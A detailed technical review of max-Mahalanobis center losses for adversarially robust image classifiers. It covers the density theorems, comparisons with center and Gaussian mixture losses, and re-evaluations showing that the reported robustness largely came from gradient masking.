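In a linear layer, these differences depend on $z$ only through its dot products with the vectors $W_i-W_y$. With ten classes, those vectors span at most nine dimensions. The wide CIFAR-10 network described earlier has a 640-dimensional feature, so moving the feature along at least 631 independent directions has no effect on the loss. In the remaining dimensions, the loss keeps falling as the true class's logit rises further above the others. With two classes, the loss is 0.13 for a gap of 2, 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.00005 for a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by pushing the feature further out.

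To put a formula on this drift, Pang and colleagues study logits of the form

$$h_i=-a_i\|z-\mu_i\|^2+\beta_i,$$

where a larger $a_i$ means a tighter class. Ordinary softmax is the case with all $a_i=1$, $\mu_i=W_i/2$ and $\beta_i=b_i+\|W_i\|^2/4$. For an image of class $k$, they keep only the strongest wrong class $j$, so that the loss is approximately $\log(1+e^{h_j-h_k})$. The features with loss $c$ then satisfy $h_k-h_j=-\log(e^c-1)$. If $a_k$ and $a_j$ differ, these features form a sphere with squared radius

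$$R^2(c)=Q_{kj}+\frac{\log(e^c-1)}{a_k-a_j},\qquad Q_{kj}=\frac{a_ka_j\|\mu_k-\mu_j\|^2}{(a_k-a_j)^2}+\frac{\beta_k-\beta_j}{a_k-a_j}.$$

Theorem 1 is the resulting density:

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_{kj}\,q_{kj}(c)}{\Big[Q_{kj}+\frac{\log(e^c-1)}{a_k-a_j}\Big]^{(p-1)/2}}.$$

Here $N_{kj}$ is the number of training images of class $k$ whose strongest wrong class is $j$, $q_{kj}(c)$ is the distribution of their losses, and $p$ is the number of values in the feature. Features with a given loss are spread over a sphere, more thinly when the sphere is larger.

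If class $k$ is looser than class $j$, the sphere grows without limit as the loss goes to zero, so the images with the lowest losses are the most scattered. The radius grows slowly. With $a_k=1$, $a_j=2$, equal biases and centers 2 apart, it is 3.5 at a loss of 0.01 and 4.7 at a loss of one millionth. But in 640 dimensions, the sphere's surface area grows with the 639th power of the radius. Pang and colleagues add that in practice batch normalization, which keeps the values inside a network on a standard scale, stops features from moving to infinity.

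If class $k$ is the tighter one, the sphere shrinks to a point before the loss reaches zero, so the loss has a positive minimum. Pang and colleagues object that this minimum biases the predictions, but it is usually negligible. It is 0.0003 in the same example with the two values of $a$ swapped, and it falls exponentially with the squared distance between the centers.

Both cases require classes to differ in tightness. Ordinary softmax and MM-LDA give every class the same $a$, which flattens the sphere into a plane. The region between two parallel planes has infinite volume, so the definition of density gives no useful number. For these two losses, Pang and colleagues show only that training does not control the density. This result is correct, but weaker than the claim in their abstract that softmax losses encourage features "to spread over the space sparsely".

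### The max-Mahalanobis center loss

The MMC loss drops softmax from training and measures the distance to the right center directly:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{MMC}}(x,y)=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2.$$

The centers are the max-Mahalanobis centers from MM-LDA, computed once before training. Pang and colleagues give each center a length of 10, which matches the earlier setting of $C=100$ for the squared length.

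A trained network assigns an image to the class with the nearest center. MM-LDA uses the same decision rule and differs only in how it trains the feature extractor. Anyone who wants probabilities can still apply softmax to the products $\mu_i^\top z$ after training.

The new loss also repairs a gap in the derivation of MM-LDA, which dropped the term $-\log P(z)$ that would have held the features to the Gaussian model. Putting the term back gives, for equally common classes,

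$$-\log P(y\mid z)-\log P(z)=-\log P(z,y)=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2+\text{constant}.$$

This is the MMC loss. Unlike MM-LDA, it penalizes a feature for overshooting its center as much as for falling short of it.

The gradient of the MM-LDA loss with respect to the feature is $\sum_i p_i\mu_i-\mu_y$, while that of the MMC loss is $z-\mu_y$. With ten classes and a feature at the origin, both have length 10 and point the same way. If the feature moves a tenth of the way to its center, the true class's logit is already 11 above the others. The MM-LDA gradient has then shrunk to 0.0015, while the MMC gradient still has length 9, even though the feature is only 0.75 from the nearest boundary, compared with 7.45 at the center. An MM-LDA network can therefore reach a very low training loss with a small fraction of the theoretical margin, whereas the MMC gradient reaches zero only at the center, where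 the feature has the full margin. This is arguably a better reason for the new loss than density, although it applies to features, not pixels.

The loss also limits feature length, because $\|z-\mu_y\|$ is at least the difference between $\|z\|$ and 10. Face-recognition methods of the time often scaled every feature to a fixed length instead. Pang and colleagues argue in their appendix that this scaling removes a degree of freedom and may reduce the network's capacity. Later in 2020, several of them adopted the same scaling in hypersphere embedding.

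### Theorem 2 and its exponent

Under MMC, all features of class $k$ with loss $c$ lie on a sphere of radius $r=\sqrt{2c}$ around the class center. This needs no approximation. With $N_k$ for the number of training images in the class and $q_k(c)$ for the distribution of their losses, Theorem 2 states that

$$\mathrm{SD}(z)\propto\frac{N_k\,q_k(c)}{c^{(p-1)/2}}.$$

Pang and colleagues conclude that the density rises steeply as the loss approaches zero, the opposite of what can happen under softmax.

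The exponent is slightly wrong. The proof multiplies the surface area of the sphere by $\Delta c$, but $\Delta c$ is a difference in loss and not a thickness. The actual thickness of the shell is $\Delta r=\Delta c/r$, so its volume is

$$\mathrm{Vol}(\Delta B)\propto r^{p-1}\cdot\frac{\Delta c}{r}=r^{p-2}\,\Delta c\propto c^{(p-2)/2}\,\Delta c,$$

and the exponent should be $(p-2)/2$. For a feature of 640 numbers, this changes 319.5 to 319, which hardly matters. In two dimensions, where Pang and colleagues draw their illustrations, the correct exponent is zero, and shells with the same $\Delta c$ have the same area at every distance from the center. Theorem 1 contains the same slip, but there the correction helps their case. Near zero loss the shells around a tighter class are thicker than the proof assumes, so the density is lower still.

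A bigger difficulty is that $q_k(c)$ also changes with $c$. Suppose that the features of a class form a round Gaussian cloud of standard deviation 1 around their center. Then $q_k(c)$ is proportional to $c^{(p-2)/2}e^{-c}$. The power of $c$ cancels against the corrected denominator, leaving a density proportional to $e^{-c}$, which has a finite peak at the center. With the published exponent, the same cloud would have infinite density there. So the formula alone does not show that features concentrate at the center. They concentrate because the loss shrinks the whole cloud, and halving every distance to the center multiplies the density by $2^p$.

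By the same calculation, doubling all features and centers divides the density by $2^p$ without changing any prediction. Comparisons of density between two networks therefore mean little unless they account for the spacing of the centers.

Pang and colleagues see a further advantage in the image counts that appear in the two theorems. Theorem 1 contains $N_{kj}$, the number of images with a particular pair of true class and strongest wrong class, which averages about $N/L^2$ for $N$ images and $L$ classes. Theorem 2 contains $N_k$, the number of images in class $k$, which averages $N/L$. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $N_{kj}$ averages about 500 and $N_k$ averages 5,000. For ImageNet, with 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes, the averages are about 1.3 and 1,300.

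This comparison overstates the advantage. Grouping the images of a class by their strongest wrong class divides the region they occupy as well as the images. Each group fills only the part of the sphere where class $j$ is the strongest wrong class, but the proof of Theorem 1 divides the number of images in the group by the volume of the whole shell. Each group has fewer images, but its region is correspondingly smaller, so its density is not necessarily lower.

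### Center loss and Gaussian mixture losses

Researchers in face recognition had already used distance to a class center. A face-recognition system has to tell apart people who were not in its training data, so it compares features directly and needs the features of each person to lie close together. For this purpose Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *A Discriminative Feature Learning Approach for Deep Face Recognition*, introduced the center loss and added it to softmax cross-entropy:

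$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{CE}}+\frac{\lambda}{2}\|z-c_y\|^2.$$

Their centers $c_y$ move during training. After each batch, the method shifts the center of class $j$ toward the $m_j$ features of that class in the batch,

$$c_j\leftarrow c_j-\eta\,\frac{\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}(c_j-z_i)}{1+m_j},$$

with a rate $\eta$ below 1 to limit the effect of mislabeled images. On a standard test of whether two photographs show the same person, adding the center loss raised accuracy from 97.37% to 99.28%.

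Wen and colleagues needed softmax because, without it, the network can map every image to zero, the centers follow, and the loss is zero although the features carry no information. Softmax keeps the classes apart while the center loss pulls each class together, and $\lambda$ balances the two. Fixed centers remove this problem. If an MMC network maps every image to zero, each image has a loss of 50, since each center has length 10. Pang and colleagues argue that training can then focus on compactness alone. *Anchor-based Nearest Class Mean Loss for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) had already pulled features toward class anchors that, unlike Wen and colleagues' centers, were not updated from batches.

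The most closely related loss theoretically is the large-margin Gaussian mixture loss from *Rethinking Feature Distribution for Loss Functions in Image Classification* (Wan, Zhong and colleagues, 2018), which has trainable means and covariances. It has two terms. The first is cross-entropy on the mixture's class probabilities, with the squared distance to the true class's center enlarged to create a margin. The second is a likelihood term that penalizes features far from their class's center. Wan and colleagues show that the second term equals the center loss plus a constant when the covariances are identity matrices.

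Pang and colleagues apply Theorem 1 to this method, but their analysis covers only the cross-entropy term, so the drift in the theorem doesn't fairly describe the complete loss. Two years earlier, Wan and colleagues had pointed out that, with cross-entropy alone, a feature can lie far from its center and still get the right label if the other centers are farther away. They added the likelihood term for this reason. It keeps pulling a feature toward its center even after the network is confident about the image. Its weight was 0.1 in their experiments, which for unit covariances makes the pull a tenth as strong as that of MMC.

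In a later version, *Shaping Deep Feature Space towards Gaussian Mixture for Visual Classification* (2020), the second term is the likelihood under the whole mixture rather than under the Gaussian of the true class. With fixed max-Mahalanobis centers, identity covariances, no margin and equal weight on both terms, the two terms would add up to the MMC loss by the identity given above, so the methods are closely related even though one is classed as a softmax loss and the other is not.

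| Loss | Softmax in training | Class centers | Pull toward the center once the network is confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | Yes | None | Almost none |
| Center loss with softmax | Yes | Follow the features | Yes, with weight λ |
| Gaussian mixture loss of Wan and colleagues | Yes | Trained with the network | Yes, with weight 0.1 |
| MM-LDA | Yes | Fixed, maximally separated | Almost none |
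| MMC | No | Fixed, maximally separated | Yes, at full strength |

### The squared error and two variants

Pang and colleagues want the squared error's sensitivity to outliers, which statisticians often avoid because a single distant point can dominate the fit. In adversarial training, the outliers are the attacked images, whose features the attack has moved away from their center. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the features grows with distance, so these images influence training the most. With the plain distance $\|z-\mu_y\|$ as the loss, the gradient would have the same magnitude at every distance.

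They also relate MMC to adversarial logit pairing, a 2018 method by Kannan and colleagues that adds a penalty when a clean image $x$ and its attacked version $x^*$ produce different outputs. Training with MMC on both versions has a similar effect, because

$$\|z(x)-\mu_y\|^2+\|z(x^*)-\mu_y\|^2\;\ge\;\tfrac12\|z(x)-z(x^*)\|^2.$$

If the features of an image and its attacked version are both close to the same center, they are close to each other. Pang and colleagues call pulling features toward a center equivalent to pulling them toward each other, which is too strong because two features can be close to each other but far from the center. The argument also requires training on both versions of the image, while PGD-AT trains only on the attacked one.

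Fixed targets may be too rigid for difficult data sets such as ImageNet, and the appendix proposes two variants for them. Pang and colleagues left the testing of both to future work. The elastic version lets each center $\mu_y$ move but ties it to its fixed position $\mu_y^*$:

$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{EMC}}=\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2+\frac{1}{2\gamma}\|\mu_y-\mu_y^*\|^2.$$

As $\gamma$ goes to zero, this becomes the MMC loss. As $\gamma$ grows, the tie to the fixed centers weakens, until in the limit only a center loss without softmax remains, which collapses to zero.

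The other variant, which is hierarchical, drops the assumption that all classes are equally unrelated. A truck has more in common with a car than with a frog, but the standard max-Mahalanobis centers put all three the same distance apart. The hierarchical variant arranges the classes in a tree. It places the main groups around the origin with the usual procedure, then places the members of each group around that group's center with a smaller radius, repeating this down to single classes.

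Such a tree would also apply the limit of $p+1$ to the branches at each fork instead of to the total number of classes. The standard procedure fails for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with a feature of 512 numbers. A tree with forty groups of 25 classes would fit easily, but the distances within each group would be smaller.

### Does density make a classifier robust?

The density in both theorems counts the features of training images. An attacker starts from a new image and changes its pixels, and the definition does not constrain where the changed image lands in feature space. The Lipschitz objection to MM-LDA therefore applies here too, even to a network that reaches infinite density by mapping every training image exactly to its center.

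Using MMC inside adversarial training partly addresses this, since the loss then also pulls attacked training images toward the centers. But the CIFAR-10 network that Schmidt and colleagues trained already classified attacked training images correctly and still failed on attacked test images. Packing the training features more tightly does not by itself close the gap between training and test accuracy under attack.

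Much of the density also comes from directions that don't affect the label. The nearest center depends only on the feature's position in the nine dimensions that the ten centers span. For a 640-dimensional feature, halving the spread in the other 631 dimensions would multiply the density by $2^{631}$ without changing any decision.

A more basic problem with the appeal to Schmidt and colleagues is that their theorem concerns the number of independent samples in input space. Each new sample adds information about $\theta$, but moving the features of existing samples closer together does not. Their lower bound also covers every procedure that turns samples into a classifier, including training a network with MMC, so no choice of loss could get below it in their Gaussian model.

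The bound depends on the type of data, so a better method could still reduce the number of samples needed. Schmidt and colleagues also study inputs whose entries are all $+1$ or $-1$, each agreeing with its class pattern slightly more often than not. If the attacker can change each entry by less than 1, rounding every entry back to $+1$ or $-1$ undoes the attack, and a single sample is again enough. Linear classifiers without this rounding still need many more samples. Schmidt and colleagues found that a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust training on MNIST, whose digits are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Rounding works on the $\pm 1$ inputs and on MNIST because their entries are at or near one of two values. MMC could reduce the need for images in the same way if its tight, evenly spaced clusters matched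 some property of photographs, but Pang and colleagues do not identify one.

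## Did fixed class centers make classifiers robust?

The first test results for MM-LDA looked very strong. In 2018, Pang and colleagues trained two 32-layer residual networks (ResNet-32) on CIFAR-10, one with softmax and one with MM-LDA, and attacked both within a budget of 0.04, or about 10/255. Their main attack was the basic iterative method, a forerunner of PGD that starts from the image itself instead of a random point near it. Under this attack, the softmax network was 5.5% accurate and the MM-LDA network was 91.2% accurate, less than one point below its clean accuracy of 91.96%. By comparison, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was less than 50% accurate at the smaller budget of 8/255.

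Two years later, the same group got very different results. In their paper on the MMC loss, Pang and colleagues attacked an MM-LDA ResNet-32 with PGD-50 at 8/255. Its accuracy was 9.7% when the attack was untargeted (any wrong label counted) and at most 1% when it was targeted (aimed at a particular wrong label). A softmax network scored 3.6% and at most 1%, respectively. MM-LDA therefore gained a few points over softmax under the untargeted attack and showed no clear gain under the stronger, targeted one.

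### How the 2018 tests missed the adversarial examples

The results from 2018 already contained hints that something was wrong. These are the accuracies of the MM-LDA network on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Budget | One-step attack | Iterative attack | Iterative attack aimed at the least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 70.0 |
| 0.12 | 90.7 | 90.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.20 | 89.5 | 89.7 | 31.2 |

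An untargeted attack succeeds if the network gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a chosen wrong label. The targeted attack is harder, because every image it pushes into the chosen class would also count as a success for an untargeted attack. Yet here the targeted attack fooled the network far more often.

The gradients explain why. An untargeted attack uses the gradient of the training loss $-\log p_y$ to raise that loss, but this gradient nearly vanishes once the network is confident. A targeted attack lowers $-\log p_t$ for its target class $t$. The gradient of that loss with respect to the feature is $\sum_i p_i\mu_i-\mu_t$, which for a confident network is almost equal to $\mu_y-\mu_t$. This vector has length 14.9, and stepping against it moves the feature straight toward the target's center. High confidence can therefore protect an MM-LDA network from the untargeted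 attack but not from the targeted one.

Athalye and colleagues presented their checklist for gradient masking at the same conference as MM-LDA, and two of its signs appear in the table. At a budget of 0.20, the one-step attack was slightly more effective than the iterative one. Accuracy also hardly fell as the budget grew fivefold to 0.20, which allows a visible change of 51 levels out of 255.

One attack in the 2018 paper, Carlini and Wagner's, still fooled both networks on nearly 100% of images. It searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and high confidence does not stop it because it works with the differences between logits. Pang and colleagues stressed that it had to distort the images more for MM-LDA than for softmax. The average distortion on the 0-to-255 scale was 2.80 for MM-LDA and 0.67 for softmax, a factor of 4.2. In the group's 2020 tests with the same kind of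 attack, the factor was only 1.4.

The comparison with adversarial training was also weak. The 2018 baselines were softmax networks trained normally, then fine-tuned on a mixture of clean images and adversarial examples made in advance. Such a network can learn to recognize that fixed set of examples, whereas PGD-AT makes new ones during training. The fine-tuned networks kept only 7.0% and 5.3% accuracy under the iterative attack at 0.04, but these results are little evidence of what proper adversarial training would have achieved.

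MM-LDA did have one advantage unrelated to adversarial attacks. Pang and colleagues made 20 versions of CIFAR-10 with unequal class sizes, and MM-LDA was more accurate than softmax on almost all of them.

### The MMC loss in its authors' tests

For the MMC loss, the group compared six ResNet-32 networks that differed in the loss. Each trained for 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples. The attacks used steps of 2/255, and Pang and colleagues ran them several times from different random starting points. For MMC they replaced the attack's usual cross-entropy loss with one based on distances to the class centers. The accuracies at 8/255, in percent, were:

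| Training loss | Clean | Targeted PGD-10 | Untargeted PGD-10 | Targeted PGD-50 | Untargeted PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | ≤1 | 3.7 | ≤1 | 3.6 |
| Center loss with softmax | 92.8 | ≤1 | 4.4 | ≤1 | 4.3 |
| MM-LDA | 92.4 | ≤1 | 16.5 | ≤1 | 9.7 |
| Gaussian mixture loss | 92.5 | 37.6 | 19.8 | 8.9 | 4.9 |
| MMC, random centers | 92.3 | 43.5 | 29.2 | 20.9 | 18.4 |
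| MMC | 92.7 | 48.7 | 36.0 | 26.6 | 24.8 |

MMC was clearly ahead, with almost no loss of clean accuracy and little extra computation. The row with random centers is an ablation, a test that removes one ingredient to measure its contribution. These centers also have length 10 but point in random directions. Pang and colleagues concluded that pulling features tightly together helps by itself, and that the best possible spacing helps further.

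Random centers are spaced almost as widely as optimal ones. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly at right angles, and for ten classes the optimal centers are only about 5% further apart than centers at right angles. Some random pairs will be closer than this by chance, which could account for part of the six-point difference between the two rows.

The larger ResNet-110 did better than ResNet-32. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 34.4% under targeted and 31.4% under untargeted PGD-50, with 93.6% clean accuracy (94.7% for softmax). On CIFAR-100, which has the same kind of images in 100 classes, a ResNet-32 with MMC had 71.9% clean accuracy, 15.1% under targeted PGD-50 and 21.9% under untargeted PGD-50. The matching softmax network had 72.3% clean accuracy but at most 1% and 7.4% under the two attacks. A ResNet-110 with MMC reached 73.2% clean accuracy, 23.7% under the targeted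 attack and 16.5% under the untargeted one. Pang and colleagues took the larger network's results as a sign that MMC, like adversarial training, can use extra capacity to improve robustness.

### Warning signs in the same results

Several of these numbers should have raised doubts. Increasing the targeted attack from 10 to 50 steps almost halved MMC's accuracy, from 48.7% to 26.6%. In the same tests, the extra steps changed the accuracy of an adversarially trained softmax network by less than one percentage point. Pang and colleagues also ran 100 and 200 steps and found that accuracy had leveled off by step 50. This rules out some failures of the attack, but an attack can also stop improving without finding adversarial examples that exist.

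At twice the budget (16/255), the targeted attack was again stronger than the untargeted one, reducing accuracy to 13.4% compared with 17.5%. The same was true on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-32, where the accuracies were 15.1% and 21.9%. As with MM-LDA, an untargeted attack that works properly should reduce accuracy at least as much as a targeted one, which has the harder task.

MMC was less accurate under the black-box attack SPSA when the attack used larger batches. SPSA estimates the gradient without access to the network's weights. It changes all pixel values slightly in random directions, records how the loss changes, and averages over a batch of these trials. Pang and colleagues first used batches of 128, and MMC kept 57% accuracy under the untargeted version. Accuracy fell to 41% with batches of 4,096 and to 37% with 8,192. Under the targeted version, it fell from 69% to 49%.

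The first of these figures comes from a very weak attack. An image has 3,072 pixel values, and a gradient estimate averaged over $n$ random directions has an error of roughly $\sqrt{3072/n}$ times the length of the true gradient. The error is about five times that length for $n=128$ and still about 0.6 times for $n=8{,}192$.

Pang and colleagues concluded that the robustness did not come from gradient masking, because the falling SPSA numbers approach the white-box results for ten PGD steps, 36.0% and 48.7%. This agreement is fair evidence that PGD had the right gradient for the loss it was using. But SPSA used the same loss, so if that loss was a poor guide to adversarial examples, both attacks would fail in the same way and still agree.

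On CIFAR-100, SPSA was instead the stronger attack. It left MMC with 15.8% accuracy, even with noisy batches of 128, while white-box PGD with the same number of steps left 23.4%. This is one of the clearest signs of obfuscated gradients on Athalye and colleagues' checklist, since an attacker who knows the weights should never do worse than one who doesn't. But SPSA beat PGD on all five losses tested on CIFAR-100, including plain softmax (1.9% accuracy under SPSA and 8.0% under PGD), so the PGD runs were probably too weak in general.

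### Two re-evaluations

In early 2020, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen defenses, including MMC. They chose MMC to represent defenses that replace the softmax loss, and expected it to be a strong candidate because it improved on MM-LDA. They first looked at the logits and found that the largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which is very unusual for a classifier.

These values follow from the spacing of the centers, which are about 14.9 apart. If the score of a class is minus the squared distance to its center, a feature at the center of its true class scores 0 for that class and about $-14.9^2\approx-222$ for every other class. With differences this large, the probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, so the cross-entropy gradient that PGD follows is zero.

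Tramèr and colleagues tried the simplest repair, dividing the logits by a large constant, and accuracy fell from 24% to 18%. The drop bothered them because rescaling does not change any decision and should not help an attack. Still, the rescaling did not break the defense.

A likely reason is that the repair restores the gradient without giving it a good direction. Dividing by a very large constant makes all ten probabilities nearly equal. The centers sum to zero, so $\sum_i p_i\mu_i$ nearly vanishes and the gradient points along $-\mu_y$. The attack then pushes the feature from its center toward the origin, where all ten classes tie. The origin is 10 away from the center, while the boundary with any single wrong class is only 7.45 away.

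Their final attack ignores softmax altogether. It picks a wrong class $i$ and changes the image so as to minimize

$$\|z(x')-\mu_i\|^2.$$

It repeats this for each wrong class and counts the image as fooled if any attempt works. Accuracy dropped below 0.5% at a budget of 0.031.

Croce and Hein reached the same result with AutoAttack, which has no component made for MMC. They tested the group's publicly available ResNet-110, for which the original paper reported 31.4%. With all four attacks together, accuracy was 0.00%. The individual attacks were very far apart:

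| Attack | Accuracy of MMC, ResNet-110 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 93.52 |
| APGD-CE | 89.48 |
| Square Attack | 35.82 |
| Targeted FAB | 0.00 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 0.00 |

Square Attack fooled the network on 58 images in 100 without access to its weights, while APGD-CE, which maximizes cross-entropy and had access to all the weights, fooled it on only about 4. The same rounding to zero suggested by Tramèr and colleagues' logits would produce this pattern.

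The loss in targeted APGD-DLR, a ratio of logit differences, avoids this problem. For a feature on its own center, both differences are about 222, so the loss is −1. The loss rises to 0 as the feature approaches the boundary with the target class. Its gradient is small along the way but never vanishes, which is enough because the attack uses only the gradient's sign.

Other defenses that worked on the feature space did no better. Croce and Hein also tested a ResNet-110 by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), who tried to make it robust by restricting its hidden space. They measured an accuracy of 0.28%, while the original paper reported 32.32%.

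These results also settle the question about random centers. If a network with optimal centers has a true robust accuracy below 0.5%, the gap between 24.8% and 18.4% cannot be a difference in robustness at 8/255. It only shows that the group's attack was less effective against one network than against the other.

### Did the original paper use an adaptive attack?

Tramèr and colleagues write that the MMC paper "does not perform an analysis of robustness to adaptive attacks" and that its evaluation maximizes cross-entropy. The published version of the MMC paper contradicts this, since it has a section on adaptive attacks and an appendix listing their loss functions. The disagreement may come from the MMC group's released code, in which attacks maximize cross-entropy unless the user replaces the loss by hand.

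The AutoAttack results suggest that Pang and colleagues attacked a loss other than cross-entropy for their tables. The cross-entropy attack left the ResNet-110 with 89.48% accuracy, while they had reported 31.4% for that architecture. An attack on saturated cross-entropy is unlikely to have lowered accuracy that much.

The paper did adapt its attacks, but they still missed nearly all of the adversarial examples that existed. Its PGD and SPSA attacks used two losses. The untargeted attack maximizes the distance to the true center, $\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2$, and the targeted attack minimizes the distance to another center, $\tfrac12\|z-\mu_t\|^2$.

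The untargeted loss, which is the training loss with the sign reversed, is a poor guide for an attack. Its gradient is $z-\mu_y$, so it pushes the feature further in whatever direction it already deviates from its center. If that direction points directly away from the origin, or is at right angles to all the centers, the loss can grow without bound while the predicted label stays correct. If training has worked perfectly and the feature lies exactly on its center, the gradient is zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

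Pang and colleagues illustrated their adaptive attack on MNIST with a network whose feature has only two dimensions, and the attack worked much better than the cross-entropy attack. In two dimensions, the attack has few unhelpful directions in which to move the feature. But the networks they evaluated have features with many more dimensions than the nine that matter for ten classes.

Their appendix even names a better choice. To make the classifier give a wrong label, it recommends minimizing

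$$\tfrac12\|z-\mu_j\|^2-\tfrac12\|z-\mu_y\|^2=(\mu_y-\mu_j)^\top z,$$

where $j$ is the strongest wrong class. This is the difference between two logits. Its gradient with respect to the feature always has length 14.9 and points straight across the boundary. But the group used this loss only in the Carlini–Wagner attack, for which they reported the size of the distortions and not the accuracy at a fixed budget.

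The targeted loss has none of these defects, and apart from the factor of one half it is the loss Tramèr and colleagues used. Pang and colleagues apparently aimed at one target class per image, while Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. If the attempts succeeded or failed independently, four would be enough to bring accuracy from 26.6% down to 0.5%. But attempts on the same image are not independent, so all nine may be needed, and Tramèr and colleagues may also have used more steps. Still, most of the drop probably came from repeating an attack that Pang and colleagues had already written down.

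A good untargeted loss would have worked too. In a separate comparison, Croce and Hein reduced the ResNet-110's accuracy to 0.49% using the untargeted version of their logit-ratio loss with five random starts.

Before publishing, Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defenses. The designers acknowledged that the attacks worked in every case but one, in which they did not reply. The paper does not name the exception, but three of the thirteen defenses came from Pang's group, so the group was probably among those that agreed.

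### Gains that masking cannot explain

MMC changed the classifier's decisions as well as its gradients. When Pang and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each pixel, accuracy was 69.3% with MMC and 52.0% with softmax. When they rotated the images by up to 30 degrees in either direction, accuracy was 87.2% with MMC and 83.5% with softmax. Neither test uses gradients, so changes in the gradients cannot explain these gains.

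The Carlini–Wagner attack also needed larger changes to fool the MMC classifier. The smallest changes it found had an average length of 0.17 for MMC and 0.07 for softmax in the untargeted version, and 0.34 and 0.12 in the targeted version. The boundary may therefore really be two to three times as far from the images with MMC.

That is far from robustness at 8/255. A change of length 0.17, spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, moves each by 0.8 levels out of 255. The random noise in the other test has a typical length of 2.8, about sixteen times as much, yet it caused only a minority of images to be misclassified. Random noise rarely points toward a nearby boundary, while an attack searches for a direction that does. The adversarially trained softmax network in the same tests needed an average change of 0.63.

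### With adversarial training

The failure of MMC alone does not show that it is useless as a training loss within PGD-AT. Pang and colleagues tested this with the same ResNet-32, making the training examples with ten PGD steps at 8/255. One pair of networks trained on targeted attacks and another on untargeted ones. In each pair only the loss differed, so the softmax network is a proper control. The accuracies, in percent, were:

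| Training | Clean | Targeted PGD-50, 8/255 | Untargeted PGD-50, 8/255 | Untargeted PGD-50, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted, softmax | 83.7 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 16.0 |
| Targeted, MMC | 83.0 | 67.0 | 53.5 | 45.1 |
| Untargeted, softmax | 80.9 | 69.4 | 53.9 | 21.5 |
| Untargeted, MMC | 81.8 | 70.1 | 55.0 | 27.7 |

Under untargeted PGD at the usual budget, MMC gained 5.7 points with targeted training and 1.1 points with untargeted training. The group emphasized attacks not used in training, such as those at 16/255, where the gains were 29.1 and 6.2 points, respectively.

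MMC's largest gain is also the most suspicious. With targeted training, doubling the untargeted attack's budget to 16/255 cut the softmax network's accuracy from 47.8% to 16.0% but MMC's only from 53.5% to 45.1%, although neither network had trained at the larger budget. At 16/255, the targeted attack was again slightly stronger than the untargeted one on MMC, leaving 44.7% accuracy rather than 45.1%. On the softmax network it was much weaker, leaving 31.2% rather than 16.0%. The untargeted attack was probably failing on MMC for the same reasons as before.

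Croce and Hein tested a released ResNet-32 for which the paper reported 55.0%, the figure for MMC with untargeted training. AutoAttack found 43.48%. The table sets this beside their results for the network of Mądry and colleagues:

| Accuracy at 8/255 (%) | MMC with adversarial training | Mądry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ResNet-32 | WideResNet-34-10 |
| Clean images | 80.89 | 87.14 |
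| APGD-CE | 57.07 | 44.75 |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | 43.50 | 44.28 |
| Targeted FAB | 44.06 | 44.75 |
| Square Attack | 49.73 | 53.10 |
| All four together | 43.48 | 44.04 |
| Originally reported | 55.0 | 47.04 |

Adversarial training clearly gave the network a good deal of robustness, and without it the network had none. But the cross-entropy attack still overestimated the MMC network's robustness. Changing the attack's loss from cross-entropy to the logit ratio lowered the MMC network's accuracy by 13.6 points, compared with half a point for the softmax network. Even Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy below the 55.0% that the group had measured with full access to the weights.

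The two networks are similarly robust, at 43.48% and 44.04%, but the network of Mądry and colleagues is much larger and classifies 6 points more of the clean images correctly. Croce and Hein also list a ResNet-18 by Wong and colleagues (2020), trained with a fast form of adversarial training and without fixed centers, that reached 43.21% with 83.34% clean accuracy. A fairly small network could therefore reach similar robustness without MMC, which weakens the argument that the loss helped a small network catch up with a big one.

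The matched control, the softmax ResNet-32 that kept 53.9% accuracy under the group's own PGD, has no AutoAttack result. None of the 49 deterministic networks in the AutoAttack study can stand in for it, so we can only guess how it would have done. Three other adversarially trained networks in the study, by Mądry, Rice and Engstrom and their colleagues, scored 3.0 to 4.6 points below their reported accuracy. If the control lost as much, its accuracy would be about 49% to 51%, and MMC would have made the network less robust.

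That guess may be too high, since it would put a small softmax network well above Mądry and colleagues' large one. The group's PGD attack may have been too weak against both losses. But for MMC to score higher, the control would have to drop by more than 10 points, which would be unusual for a softmax network with plain adversarial training.

MMC could plausibly make adversarial training less effective. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defenses, when combined with adversarial training, are weaker than adversarial training alone. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist only the examples its own attack finds, so if the new loss makes that attack less effective, the network trains on easier examples and stays vulnerable to harder ones. Tramèr and colleagues did not test this for MMC, and the AutoAttack study covers only one of the two MMC networks with adversarial training. Nobody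 has checked the other, which used targeted training, with AutoAttack, so the gain of 5.7 points at 8/255 and the 45.1% at 16/255 are based only on the group's own PGD.

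## How does hypersphere embedding change adversarial training?

Hypersphere embedding (HE) modifies adversarial training by changing how the last layer compares a feature with each class, so that only the angle between the two matters. Its aim is more modest than that of the max-Mahalanobis losses, which were meant to make ordinarily trained networks robust but did not.

### Length and angle

Without the bias, a logit is the dot product of two vectors, so it splits into three factors:

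$$h_l=W_l^\top z=\|W_l\|\,\|z\|\cos\theta_l,$$

where $\theta_l$ is the angle between the feature and the weight vector of class $l$. Pang and colleagues remove the first two factors and then add a margin.

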